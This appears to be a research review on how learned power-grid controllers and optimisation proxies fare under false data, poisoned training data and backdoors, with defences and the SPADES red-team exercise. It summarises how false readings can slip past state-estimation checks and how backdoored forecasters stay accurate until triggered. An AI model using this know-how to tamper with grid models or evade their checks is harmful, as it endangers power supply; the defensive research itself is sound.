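*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) compares how learned and conventional controllers perform when given false data. The simulated attacker could see a controller's inputs and query its outputs, but did not know its parameters and could alter the inputs by no more than 5%. On a 39-bus voltage-control task, the average penalty of a conventional controller, which planned ahead with a linear model of the grid, rose from 1.41 to 2.44, an increase of 73%. The penalties of two learned controllers increased more than fivefold, from 2.91 to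 15.44 and from 1.42 to 8.21. Results varied widely between test cases, but this difference suggests that most of the harm came from the learned controllers rather than the false data itself.

The second test, on a grid-layout task from the contests, is weaker evidence of how false data affects good controllers, because the controller tested was already poor. It survived only about 18 steps, or an hour and a half, on an undisturbed grid. False data cut that to 5 steps and lowered the average reward by 79%.

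### Measures of robustness and resilience

Studies like these mostly reported reward and survival, each in its own way. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) proposed a common set of measures in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They define robustness as how well an agent maintains its performance under disturbance, and resilience as how quickly and fully it recovers. Their disturbers alter only the data the agent receives, not the grid itself.

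Let Rₖ be the agent's reward at step k of an undisturbed run, and Rₖ′ its reward at the same step under disturbance. The main measures of robustness are:

- Reward lost: Σₖ Rₖ − Σₖ Rₖ′.
- Actions changed: the number of steps at which the agent's choice differs from the one it would have made on clean data. A similarity score records how far the two choices differ.
- Survival time: the number of steps before the grid fails.
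- Reward per action: total reward divided by the number of steps at which the agent did something. This exposes an agent that keeps the grid running only by intervening constantly, which costs money and wears out equipment.

To measure resilience, Tjhay and colleagues add up the gap between the two reward curves and split the disturbed period into degradation time, from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and recovery time, from there to the highest reward that follows. They apply the same split to the similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states of the grid, because an agent can earn its normal reward on a grid that it has left in an unusual layout.

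The definition of recovery time can overstate how long an agent takes to recover. Suppose an agent normally earns 10 points a step, falls to 4 after a disturbance, returns to 10 after another 30 steps and happens to reach 11 after 180. The definition gives a recovery time of 180 steps, although the agent was back to normal after 30. Control room operators would want to know how long the agent takes to return to within an agreed distance of normal and stay there. Tjhay and colleagues have not yet set thresholds for any of the measures, and propose to work them out with the people who would rely on the agent.

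### Random, gradient-based and learned disturbers

Tjhay and colleagues tried the measures on a 14-bus grid in the Grid2Op simulator, with an existing controller that changes the grid's layout to relieve overloaded lines. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps (four weeks). One disturber randomly imitated faulty meters and missing data, at five different rates. Another estimated, at every step, which small changes would most lower the controller's rating of its best action. The third learned by trial and error when and how to interfere to reduce the controller's reward over the whole run.

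| Disturber | Changes allowed | Reward and survival, as a share of normal | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Average recovery time of the grid's state (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Single values lost or wrong, for half an hour on average | Mostly above 90%; lower at the highest rate | 6 to 34 | 288 to 339 |
| Gradient-based | Any value, by up to 10% | Above 90% | 1.7 | 452 |
| Learned | A few values replaced outright, or any value changed by up to 10% | Below 30% | 53 | 1,057 |

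Under the learned disturber, the agent changed about one action in 19 and lost more than 70% of its survival time. The random disturber, at its highest rate, changed one in 30 and did much less harm. The choice and timing of the changed actions evidently matter more than their number.

The disturbers were not tested on equal terms, so their results are not a fair ranking of skill. The learned disturber could set a reading to zero or to a very large number, while the gradient-based one could never move a value by more than 10%. Unlike the learned disturber, the gradient-based one also aimed to spoil each decision separately, without accounting for later steps. The gap between 90% and 30% may therefore come from learning, from the looser limits or from accounting for later steps. Running all three disturbers under the same limits would separate these causes. The distinction matters in practice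 because a simple check on plausible values would catch a reading of zero on a busy line, but not a shift of a few per cent.

Reward per action shows differences between disturbances that survival alone would miss. Under random faults, it fell well below normal even though total reward held up, so the agent was intervening more often for the same result. Under the gradient-based disturber, it rose above 120% of normal. For an operator who pays for each intervention, random meter faults might therefore be more expensive than the deliberate attack.

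The agent often recovered. In one episode with the gradient-based disturber, the agent's reward declined for about 190 steps and then took about 110 steps, or nine hours, to recover. In an episode with the learned disturber, the grid returned to its undisturbed state about 20 steps after a large deviation but took about 200 steps after a smaller one.

The averages for resilience are harder to trust. The gap between the reward curves per 1,000 steps was 47 at the lowest rate of random faults, 146 at the second and 55 at the third. It was 109 under the learned disturber, which makes that disturber look milder than random faults at the second rate. A run that ends in a blackout probably stops adding to the gap, so an agent that fails early scores better than it should. The irregular figures for random faults also suggest that 35 episodes are too few. Recovery times are therefore useful only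 when read alongside survival.

The simulation also carried out every action the agent chose. Tjhay and colleagues intend the agent to advise a human dispatcher, who might reject a strange recommendation or accept it under time pressure.

### Whether a 10% change would pass the checks

Tjhay and colleagues justify the 10% limit by citing Zheng and colleagues (2021), who wrote that state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. This is doubtful as a general rule, because state estimation tests whether readings agree with one another, not how far each has moved.

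State estimation minimises J, the sum of squared errors, with each error measured against its meter's typical error. The usual check raises an alarm if J is still too large after the fit. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, simulated a 14-bus grid with 68 readings, 27 unknowns and typical errors of 1%. J was normally about 40, and the alarm threshold was 57. If one reading alone is wrong by 10%, it is ten typical errors out, which would add 100 to J if the fit did not adjust to it. On average, the fit absorbs about 40% of that increase, so J rises by about 60, to about 100, and sets off the alarm. The same 10% error could go undetected at a meter that no other reading can contradict, or on a grid with less accurate meters. False readings that jointly obey the power-flow equations add almost nothing to J, even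 if they are far more than 10% out.

The gradient-based disturber pushes each value in whichever direction hurts the agent most, ignoring power balance. If it altered meter readings before state estimation, the check would probably catch many of its changes, so the 10% limit is too generous to an attacker at that stage. But Tjhay and colleagues place the disturbance at the agent's own input, after state estimation. An attacker there bypasses the check and can change values by more than 10% unless the agent has a check of its own, so the limit is too strict for that attacker.

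The checks may also improve. Liu and colleagues studied attackers who train a neural network on past readings and replace the whole set of measurements with its output. The standard check caught at most 5% of these false sets on grids of 14 and 118 buses, which is about its false-alarm rate on genuine data. However, a network trained this way learns the predictable part of the readings and leaves out most of the random meter noise, so the false sets fitted the grid equations too well and J was typically 4 to 44 times smaller than normal. An alarm for values of J that are either too low or too high caught between 89% and 99% of the false sets, with no more false alarms than before.

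That result depends on a good model of the noise. When the simulated noise had a different shape, or the errors of different meters were correlated, the detection rate fell to between 70% and 88%. Liu and colleagues did not consider attackers who adapt to the new test, and they studied different attacks from Tjhay and colleagues, so their detection rates do not apply to that work. Their results do show that whether an input passes state estimation depends on the particular check and grid. A tester who relies on disturbed inputs passing should run each one through the estimator and report the share that passes.

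### Training controllers on disturbed data

Adversarial training is the usual remedy. A utility cannot know which disturbance it will face, so it matters in practice whether training against one also protects against another.

Pan and colleagues retrained the first contest winner against each of their opponents and then tested each version against every opponent. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 864.

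| Opponent used in training | No opponent in test | Random opponent | Opponent favouring loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the weaker opponents helped the controller a little against those opponents and not at all against the learned one. Training against the learned opponent helped against all of them, but the best controller still lasted only 333 steps, a little over a day, against the learned opponent. The team kept the opponent fixed while the controller trained, so a new opponent trained against the improved controller might do more damage. They left training both together to future work.

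Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, found a similar pattern with false data. Their controller adjusts solar inverters, capacitor banks, transformer settings and batteries once an hour on a 123-bus distribution network, the part of the grid that delivers power to customers. The attacker has full knowledge of the controller and can shift voltage readings by up to 0.1 pu. Chung and Zhang compared an attack that computes the false readings in a single step with a stronger one that refines them repeatedly under the same limit.

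A bus more than 5% from nominal voltage counted as a violation. Over 50 simulated days, a controller trained only on clean data allowed 650 violations without an attack, 3,000 under the single-step attack and 5,437 under the refined one. Its reward, however, fell further under the single-step attack, because the reward combines voltage deviations with power losses and the cost of operating equipment. A tester who ranked the attacks by lost reward would therefore have picked the wrong one as more dangerous, so physical violations need to be counted separately.

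After training against the refined attack, the controller had no violations under either attack. After training against the single-step attack, it had none under that attack but 257 under the refined one. Protection carried over from the stronger disturbance to the weaker but not fully in the other direction, as it had for Pan and colleagues. A drawback was that the controller trained on the refined attack switched more often under the single-step attack, making 8.7 switching operations an hour compared with 6.2 under the refined attack.

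Both attacks in this test alter the same voltage readings, under the same limit, using the gradient of the controller's own network. The result does not show how the controller would handle missing data, lost lines or false battery readings. The 0.1 pu limit is also large. It is twice the permitted deviation and could make a voltage at the bottom of its range appear to be at the top. Chung and Zhang chose this limit to challenge the agent while keeping the readings realistic, but they did not run the readings through a bad-data check.

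In both studies, training on disturbed data also improved results on clean data. Extra training alone does not explain the improvement in Pan and colleagues' test, because the version trained against random outages gained almost nothing. Hard cases probably taught the controller about conditions it had seldom met. Both teams trained the controller on normal operation first, because they had found that training was difficult or unstable otherwise.

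### Several controllers at once

Some designs divide control among many agents, for example one for each group of inverters. *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2020) proposed this partly for resilience, since the other agents can keep working if one controller or communication link fails. In the paper's simulations, the group performed as well as a single central agent.

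Dividing control among agents creates its own vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) point to the agents' reliance on shared measurements and communication. False data sent to one agent can also affect others. For example, an agent that receives a falsely low voltage reading may raise its reactive power output. This raises the true voltage nearby, so a neighbouring agent with accurate meters lowers its own output. The neighbour's correction hides part of the error and uses up capacity that it may need later. If both agents have false readings, neither can correct the error.

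Outside the grid literature, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) proves an upper bound on the harm from disturbing agents. The bound grows with the square of the number of disturbed agents but only linearly with the size of the disturbance. The paper also shows that undisturbed agents can offset part of the harm. Real harm may not follow the bound, but if it does, small changes to many agents would be worse than a large change to one. A test that disturbs a single agent would then understate the risk, so a red team should vary the number of agents as well as the size of the change.

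Chung and Zhang describe earlier work in which an agent learns to restore voltage balance by adjusting the settings of uncompromised inverters after an attacker has altered the others.

### The gap between simulator and grid

All these controllers and their opponents learned in simulators. Even without an attacker, a controller can fail on a real grid because the grid differs from the simulated one. Marchesini and colleagues call more realistic simulators a necessary next step before deployment.

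*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of this gap. The study used the layout of a real low-voltage network in northern Germany to simulate a future year in which solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps strain the network. The controller could observe and adjust only a tenth of the buses. A conventional classifier first checked whether anything was wrong, and a learned agent then set how much generation or demand to cut.

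The controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% with accurate data and by 98.8% with realistic meter noise. The team then trained a version on a model whose line properties were typically wrong by about 5%, as they might be where records are incomplete or cables have aged. When tested on the grid with the correct properties, this version reduced the total by 79.6%. Of 726 cases with violations, 301 still had one afterwards, compared with 60 when the model was accurate.

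Much of the problem arose before the learned agent could act, because the classifier missed 9.2% of violations, up from 0.3%. When the agent did act, it tended to cut too little, which Hoppe and colleagues trace to a model that overestimated the lowest voltages. Different errors in the line data could have biased the controller towards needless cuts instead, so 79.6% is one of many possible outcomes. Most of the remaining violations were close to the limit, and the controller still did much better than no control.

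A change of simulator can also alter which method looks best. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) tested controllers for a virtual power plant, a group of small generators, batteries and flexible loads that an operator runs as one. The controllers had trained on a fast simulator that treats the network as a single bus. When they were tested in a more detailed simulator, the operating cost of one controller, based on a language model, rose by 8.4%, and the ranking of the methods changed in part.

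Hoppe and colleagues' controller tolerated random meter noise but performed worse with modest errors in the grid model. Most studies of attacks, however, disturb the readings and assume that the model is right. Chen and colleagues argued in 2021 that utilities should test for sensitivity to false data when they commission a controller. The German results suggest testing errors in line data at the same stage and combining them with false readings, since a controller that already cuts too little has less margin against an attack.

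## Tests with corrupted training data

Data poisoning changes the model itself, so it can cause damage long after the adversary has gone, whereas input manipulation misleads a proxy only while the false readings last. If false records had produced the faulty weight in the single-unit proxy for the one-line grid, for example, the proxy would overload the line whenever demand rose above 80 MW, even with accurate live readings. This would continue until someone retrained it on clean data. A model that acts every five minutes and is retrained every 30 days makes 8,640 decisions between retrainings.

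The two attacks also need different access. An adversary who manipulates inputs has to reach the live data during the attack, while one who poisons a model has to reach the training records only once, perhaps months earlier and far from the control room. However, the poisoner loses control over timing, and the developer can test the damaged model before anyone uses it. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that avoids both problems by leaving the model accurate until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, but the adversary then needs access to the live data as well.

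### Whether training is secure

In their 2024 review, Agah and colleagues attribute the shortage of research on poisoning to the assumption that training is secure. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) reported no known earlier work on backdoors in power systems. *Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024) still described defences against poisoning as less investigated, and reported very few studies of adversaries who corrupt both training data and live inputs.

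The assumption is reasonable for a team that generates every case with its own solver on its own computers. But many teams download shared collections of solved cases or take whole models from a public library, as Parker did for the surrogate in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*. One altered file could affect every model built on it, although more people might notice a change to a widely used file. Agah and colleagues (2025) point to a more mundane opportunity for tampering: most proxies learn from cases solved in MATPOWER, which researchers move to another programming environment before training.

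Controllers learn from a simulator, so the simulator must be trustworthy too. Outside the grid literature, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that an attacker who tampers with the simulator can plant a backdoor in an agent without altering its rewards.

Frequent retraining limits how long a poisoned model stays in use, but each update gives an attacker another chance to introduce false records, and hourly updates leave little time to check them. A design that accepts new grid layouts without retraining, such as Chehade and Zhu's, avoids much of this risk.

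The assumption is weakest when several organisations train a model together. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) explains that they might do so because privacy law and the North American security rules for critical infrastructure stop them from pooling their data. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own records and shares only the resulting model parameters. This dilutes the influence of any one corrupted participant, but no participant can inspect the others' data. In the scheme of Dindar, Saner and colleagues, a trained model represents a distribution network's limits inside an OPF shared with the transmission operator. The transmission operator would also be relying on training it did not carry out.

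### Three DC-OPF proxies trained on false data

The most direct evidence on grid optimisers comes from the 2025 study by Agah and colleagues, who trained a penalty-based proxy, DC3 and LOOP-LC on 200 samples from a 200-bus grid, first with clean data and then with altered loads. The simulated adversary knew the data set well and each network's architecture roughly. It aimed to make the proxies schedule more generation than necessary, and could change each load by up to 75% of its original value.

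| Proxy | Optimality gap, clean → corrupted | Average infeasibility, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.114 → 2.204 | 0.06 → 29.95 |
| DC3 | 0.017 → 2.773 | 0.10 → 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.038 → 0.110 | 0 → 0 |

Infeasibility here is the distance from the proxy's answer to the nearest feasible dispatch, and the paper gives no unit for it. A gap of 2.204 means the cost differed from the optimum by 220%. DC3 was the most accurate of the three proxies on clean data and the least accurate on corrupted data, so a benchmark on clean data would have been a poor guide to which proxy best withstands poisoning. Smaller changes to the loads also caused the penalty and DC3 proxies to produce infeasible answers.

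The study shows that poisoning can ruin a proxy, but it gives little evidence of how likely that is. It used only 200 samples, and the paper does not report repeating the test on other samples or explain how the 200 were split between training and testing. The adversary also appears to have altered every record. Someone who could alter only a few per cent of a large dataset might do much less harm.

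Agah and colleagues' claim that the changes would escape notice is doubtful. They reasoned that operators would spot loads that had doubled or fallen to zero, so they set the limit somewhat below 100%. They also argue that the changes would be hard to see because most values in the data set were much smaller than 1. But those values depend on the choice of units, and a 75% change is equally large in any unit. In the utility data described earlier, total demand stayed within about 8% of its mean over a whole day. The team did not run any detector on the altered records.

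Comparing total generation with total demand would probably have exposed many of the corrupted records, because the two are equal in every correct DC-OPF record. If a record's loads are 75% too low and its dispatch is unchanged, generation is four times demand. A penalty-based proxy that learned this ratio would dispatch four times the power needed and, if cost is proportional to output, would cost 300% more than the optimum. The reported 220% is of the same order, so the size of the changes may account for most of the damage. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have shown how much the adversary's knowledge added.

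DC3's result is harder to explain. Its completion step should keep supply equal to demand whatever the network has learned, so surplus generation cannot account for the extra cost. The proxy may have pushed some generators far outside their limits, but the paper reports only a single distance for all the constraints combined. Chehade and Zhu also list DC3 among the methods that learn without solved examples. For such a method, a false load is a different problem to solve. Agah and colleagues, however, describe their attack in terms of error against known generation targets, so their DC3 figures may depend on how they adapted the method.

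### What a feasible design protects

LOOP-LC stayed feasible because its mapping formula comes from the grid's constraints and is not learned. In the one-line grid, where the formula is g = 40 + 40v, the worst poisoned training can do is teach the network to return v = −1. The local generator then supplies all 100 MW for 5,000 dollars an hour, 92% above the optimum, but the line is never overloaded.

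The cost has no such protection, and LOOP-LC's optimality gap almost tripled, from 3.8% to 11%. On a dispatch that should cost 2,600 dollars an hour, the increase adds about 187 dollars an hour, or 134,000 dollars over a 30-day month. An operator might take longer to notice this than an obviously impossible dispatch, because there are no alarms or overloaded lines.

The design also does not protect against errors in the constraint data. If a false record gave the line's limit as 100 MW instead of 80 MW, the formula would become g = 50 + 50v, and at v = 1 the proxy would overload the line by 25%. The 2025 study did not test this case, because its adversary changed only the loads. The design does not suit every dispatch problem. *Optimization Learning* (2025) tested LOOP-LC only on problems without reserve requirements, because LOOP-LC's mapping did not support the form of reserve requirements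 used in that paper.

*LOOP-MAC* (Li, Ruda and Mohammadi, 2023) applies the same idea to a virtual power plant with 100 agents. Each agent's schedule stays within its own devices' limits however badly its network is trained. The agents must also deliver an agreed total, which is not guaranteed. With clean training, they missed the total by an average of 0.75% of their combined power. Poisoned training data could increase that error without breaking any device limit, though the paper does not test this.

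The Loop-OPF design by Chehade and Zhu also protects the cost of the dispatch in DC-OPF. Training sets only its step sizes, so poisoned data cannot change the answer it reaches once its iterations converge. Bad step sizes could still slow the iterations or prevent convergence. An operator can detect that, but then needs another way to produce a dispatch before the deadline.

### AC-OPF, forecasts and shared training

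Agah and colleagues planned to repeat their test on AC-OPF proxies, but no such study seems to have followed. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, examined the security of AC-OPF proxies for grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses, but trained all their models on normal operating data and disturbed only the inputs. Little is therefore known about how poisoning would affect a proxy that has to satisfy voltage limits and reactive power balance.

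There is more evidence on forecasting models. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that predict the output of solar panels and other small energy resources. A conventional optimiser then used each forecast to run a distribution network. The table shows results for a model without a backdoor and for a backdoored model with its trigger present, averaged over four grids of 13 to 123 buses. The gap is how far each result was from the one a perfect forecast would have allowed.

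| Task | Gap, no backdoor → triggered | Voltage violations, no backdoor → triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 → 0.873 | 0.12% → 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 → 0.185 | 0.07% → 0.28% |
| Both, with electric-car charging | 0.031 → 0.278 | 0.14% → 0.48% |

In one case on the 33-bus grid, the false forecast overstated solar output. The batteries did not charge enough in advance, the network bought power at peak prices, and the operator had to interrupt car charging in the evening. The settings of the transformer and capacitor banks did not change. In a variant where the operator could not curtail charging, the optimiser found no feasible solution.

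Without the trigger, the backdoored models' average forecast error was only 4% to 16% higher than that of clean models, so they might well have passed a routine accuracy test. Forecast error was also a poor measure of harm when the trigger was present. Chen and colleagues found that an older type of backdoor could move the forecast further from the truth yet cause a smaller operating loss. A red team therefore has to measure how a false forecast affects costs and voltages.

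Chen and colleagues describe an adversary who cannot see the model's architecture or training details, but in their experiments they trained the forecaster with a procedure designed for the attack, which assumes greater access. The results therefore apply best to a utility that buys a finished model from an untrustworthy supplier, and are weaker evidence about an outsider who can only alter some of the utility's records.

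In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) studied controllers trained jointly by four microgrids, small networks that can disconnect from the main grid. Malicious participants sent corrupted parameter updates to a central server, an attack closely related to data poisoning. The server's defence first discards extreme values. If the four participants propose changing a parameter by 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 130, a plain average gives 33.25, while averaging only the middle two values gives 1.1. The full method, which also gives more weight to participants that perform well, reduced the error in the combined update by 98.62%.

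That figure measures the error in the model's parameters. It doesn't show how many overloads or blackouts the defence prevented. The malicious updates were also easy to recognise, because their distance from the correct value was 22 to 131 times the size of a normal update. The convergence result that Peivand and Nosratabadi cite for the defence requires fewer than a quarter of participants to be malicious, so with four microgrids, none can be. Another weakness is that the defence's weights depend on performance scores that each microgrid reports about itself.

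### Provenance, screening and a trusted solver

A provenance check establishes where each record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The US National Security Agency and its partners recommend this in *AI Data Security* (2025), which covers risks from the data supply chain, poisoned data and gradual changes in the data, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, addresses the guidance to operators of critical infrastructure, among others, in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). A digital fingerprint taken when MATPOWER solves the cases and checked just before training would reveal any change in between, but not whether a record was already false when the fingerprint was taken.

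Data screening checks the training records for corruption. Simple tests of range limits and power balance should catch crude changes like those in the 2025 study of DC-OPF proxies. Learned screens check subtler relationships, such as loads that normally rise and fall together. Chowdhury and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal data, which makes larger errors on records that break the usual pattern. But such a screen must be trained on clean data, and an adversary who can poison the proxy's training data may be able to poison the screen's too.

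Chen and colleagues measured how well two learned screens, both trained on clean data, recognised poisoned records. They scored each screen by the probability that it ranks a random poisoned record as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The screens scored 0.78 and 0.82 against an older, cruder attack, but only about 0.50 against the new one. Physical checks also found oddities in some older attacks, such as solar output at night, but almost none in the new one.

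Developers can check training data for optimal power flow more rigorously than data for most uses of machine learning, because a trusted solver can recompute the correct answer to any training case. If 1% of the records have wrong answers, re-solving 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking every record is often practical. MATPOWER needed 290 milliseconds per case for the 200-bus grid, so 50,000 cases would take about four hours. For AC-OPF, the solver may have stopped at a different local optimum, so a mismatch does not prove tampering, and the developer should compare feasibility and generation cost as well as the dispatch. The check cannot show whether the loads are realistic. It also does not help with forecasts, because the optimiser may correctly solve a case built on a wrong forecast.

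After training, a developer can use the solver again to produce a set of solved cases that is kept out of the training data. The developer can test every new version on this set before release and keep the previous version ready to return to service. The poisoned penalty and DC3 proxies would have failed such a test. LOOP-LC, with its 11% gap, would have failed only if the developer had set a limit on cost. A well-made backdoor would probably pass, because the test cases are unlikely to contain its trigger. A certified bound would still hold for a backdoored model, even when the trigger is present, as long as the input lies within the certified range.

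## An independent red-team exercise on a learned controller

In many of the studies described so far, the same researchers trained the model, designed the attack and judged the result. SPADES, a project funded by the US Department of Energy, divided these jobs between two organisations. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built a learned controller to protect local grids that have many batteries and solar panels, and a team from the engineering company Siemens tried to defeat it. The project ran from January 2020 to July 2023. The laboratory put the project's total value at 3.2 million dollars, of which the department paid 3 million.

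### The controller and the division of roles

Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. Inverters can also adjust nearby voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, and many accept new settings remotely. An intruder who changed many inverters' settings at once could disturb a whole distribution network, even if each change looked harmless. According to the project's final report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)* (2023), the controller responds by adjusting the devices the intruder has not reached to offset the disturbance.

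The approach came from an earlier project, CIGAR, which covered only solar panels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020) describes how that project trained its agent. Each simulation ran for 700 seconds on a 37-bus network. Between simulations, the software changed the load, the sunshine and the share of compromised inverters, but not the network.

In SPADES, Berkeley's team designed and trained the controller and ran its own experiments. Siemens added simulated attacks to the project's software and used an automated search to find the most harmful ones. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA), which represents customer-owned utilities, built the controller into a modelling tool for its members.

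### What counted as harm

The final report names three measures of harm: loss of supply (how many loads lose power and for how long), voltage oscillation and voltage imbalance. The third arises because most grids deliver power in three phases, whose voltages should be equal in size. A common measure of imbalance is

(largest difference between any phase and the average of the three) / (average of the three).

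If the phases are at 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98 pu, the average is 1.00 and the imbalance is 2%. All three voltages are within 5% of nominal, so a test that counted only voltage violations would not detect a problem. But imbalance can cause much larger differences between the currents in a three-phase motor, which overheat its windings.

The search was supposed to maximise all three measures. However, Siemens wrote in its account, appended to the final report, that it had not pursued oscillation or loss of supply, because both needed more detailed modelling. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether an attack could have cut off customers' supply.

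### Real devices and a simulated grid

Berkeley ran its experiments in autumn 2022 at a laboratory with rooftop solar panels and household batteries. The final report calls the experiments hardware-in-the-loop tests, meaning that real equipment exchanges signals with a simulated grid. In these tests, the panels and batteries sent measurements to the simulation but received no signals back. The controller's commands went to simulated batteries because the real ones could not accept commands for reactive power.

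The battery measurements set a limit on what the controller could do. An inverter with capacity S that is delivering active power p can also supply or absorb reactive power up to

q = √(S² − p²).

For example, a 5 kVA inverter delivering 3 kW has 4 kVAr to spare, but at 4 kW it has only 3 kVAr. The controller used only this spare capacity, so it could correct voltages without reducing the active power the batteries were providing.

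In both published experiments, a simulated attack disabled some of the batteries and left the phases unequal. In one, the remaining batteries were also helping to limit the power drawn from the main grid. The controller reduced both the average and the worst imbalance by about one percentage point, and the batteries' normal service was almost unchanged. The practical value of that reduction depends on the starting level, since one point is half of a 2% imbalance but only a sixth of a 6% imbalance.

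The experiments show that the controller could work with realistic solar and battery data. No command reached a real battery, so they did not test whether real devices would have carried out its commands in time.

Berkeley's team also concluded that the controller was effective when up to about 40% of inverter capacity was compromised, provided the attack was spread fairly evenly. Above that level, the controller could reduce the harm but not remove it. Its performance depended heavily on the network's layout and on where the compromised and healthy devices were.

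### What the red team found

Siemens found scenarios in which the controller was ineffective. The table compares its tests with Berkeley's two experiments.

| | Berkeley's experiments | Siemens' red team |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of attack | Set by the developers | Automated search for the most harm |
| Equipment | Measurements from real panels and batteries; simulated grid and control | Simulation only |
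| Devices open to attack | Batteries | Batteries, inverters and older regulation and protection equipment |
| Result | Imbalance about one percentage point lower | Weaker performance outside the training set; no effective protection in some scenarios |

The red team was originally meant to work with hardware too. Arnold (2020), in *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)*, scheduled its experiment at the same laboratory for autumn 2022. The published failures occurred in software, so they do not show how real equipment would have behaved under the same attacks.

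The final report explains the main finding in two ways. Its chapter on the red team attributes the weaker performance to attack scenarios outside the training set, while its conclusions attribute it to networks other than the one used in training. If only the network is unfamiliar, a utility could address this by training a controller on its own network, but that controller could still fail if the attack is unfamiliar too.

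The report illustrates one failure but does not state how many scenarios Siemens tried or how often the controller failed, so readers cannot judge how hard Siemens had to search to find it.

Siemens' appended accounts deal mainly with building the search tool and appear not to compare the same attack with the controller on and off. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the controller merely failed to help or made matters worse. The difference matters because a controller that fails to help in some attacks may still be worth installing, but one that sometimes makes an attack worse needs a safeguard that can switch it off.

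### Recommendations without a retest

The Berkeley team recommended training on a wider range of scenarios, or switching between control policies as conditions change. They suggested that utilities could train a separate controller for each network for now, and that researchers should work towards a single agent that can control many networks.

Training a controller for each network requires computing power that many utilities lack, especially small cooperatives. NRECA ran into this problem when its modelling tool struggled to train new controllers. In June 2023, the most practical option was to send the specifications to Berkeley, which would train a controller on its high-performance computers. NRECA recommended renting processors when needed, but the project ended in July, before there was time to set this up. Distribution networks also change layout, so even a controller trained for one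 utility would need to handle several layouts.

No retest of the controller appears to be public. The SPADES final report, which ends with the recommendations, is still the first entry in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Recent & Upcoming Talks*. So there seems to be no public evidence that a more widely trained controller, or a separate one for each network, would have withstood the scenarios that defeated the original or any found by a new search. Outsiders may be able to test this, because Berkeley planned to release the software in August 2023 with tutorials on changing the attack, the training and the network.

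### What independence added

The final report states that the red team did not interact with the rest of the project team, but Siemens' accounts describe discussing the scope and the measures of harm with Berkeley. Agreeing on the scope is a normal first stage of red teaming, so this contact does not discredit the results. But Siemens was a project partner working as a separate team, which made it less independent than an outside evaluator would have been. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)*, the project's web page, also lists a paper that the red team wrote with Berkeley's project leader, Daniel Arnold.

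The two teams also shared a simulator. If it misrepresented the grid, the controller could have learned the error and the red team could have missed it. Hoppe and colleagues' test with wrong line properties showed that such errors matter. A more independent test would use a second simulator or real equipment.

Even so, the separate team changed what utilities could learn from the project. Berkeley's two experiments both succeeded, and on their own they would have supported a much simpler recommendation to adopt the controller. The red team's work added a warning that a controller trained on one network may not protect another. Siemens, whose task was to find failures, also had a different incentive from Berkeley, which had to build something that worked.

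The developers could have found the same weakness themselves by testing the controller on a second network. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) similarly tested trained controllers on unseen grid layouts and, in separate stress tests, with lines out of service. SPADES did not include a second team of insiders using the same search, so it cannot show how much of the finding came from the red team's independence and how much from the search tool or the wider choice of attacks.

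### Limits of the evidence for transmission and OPF

SPADES tested the control of small devices on distribution networks. Its main measure of harm, voltage imbalance between the three phases, does not appear in the OPF equations given earlier, which treat the phases as equal and so use one voltage per bus. The exercise did not include the transmission problems described in earlier sections, such as overloaded lines and the loss of a large generator. One controller's failure to correct voltage imbalance is weak evidence about how another would handle those transmission problems.

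The consequences of failure also differ. The SPADES controller acts when an attack is already under way, so if it does nothing useful, the grid is no worse off than without it. An optimisation proxy's errors, however, can overload a line on an otherwise healthy grid. A proxy may also have a repair step or a solver behind it, and SPADES tested neither. SPADES therefore adds little to the evidence that proxies and surrogates do badly on unfamiliar grids, which comes from direct tests such as Jolotia and Pareek's.

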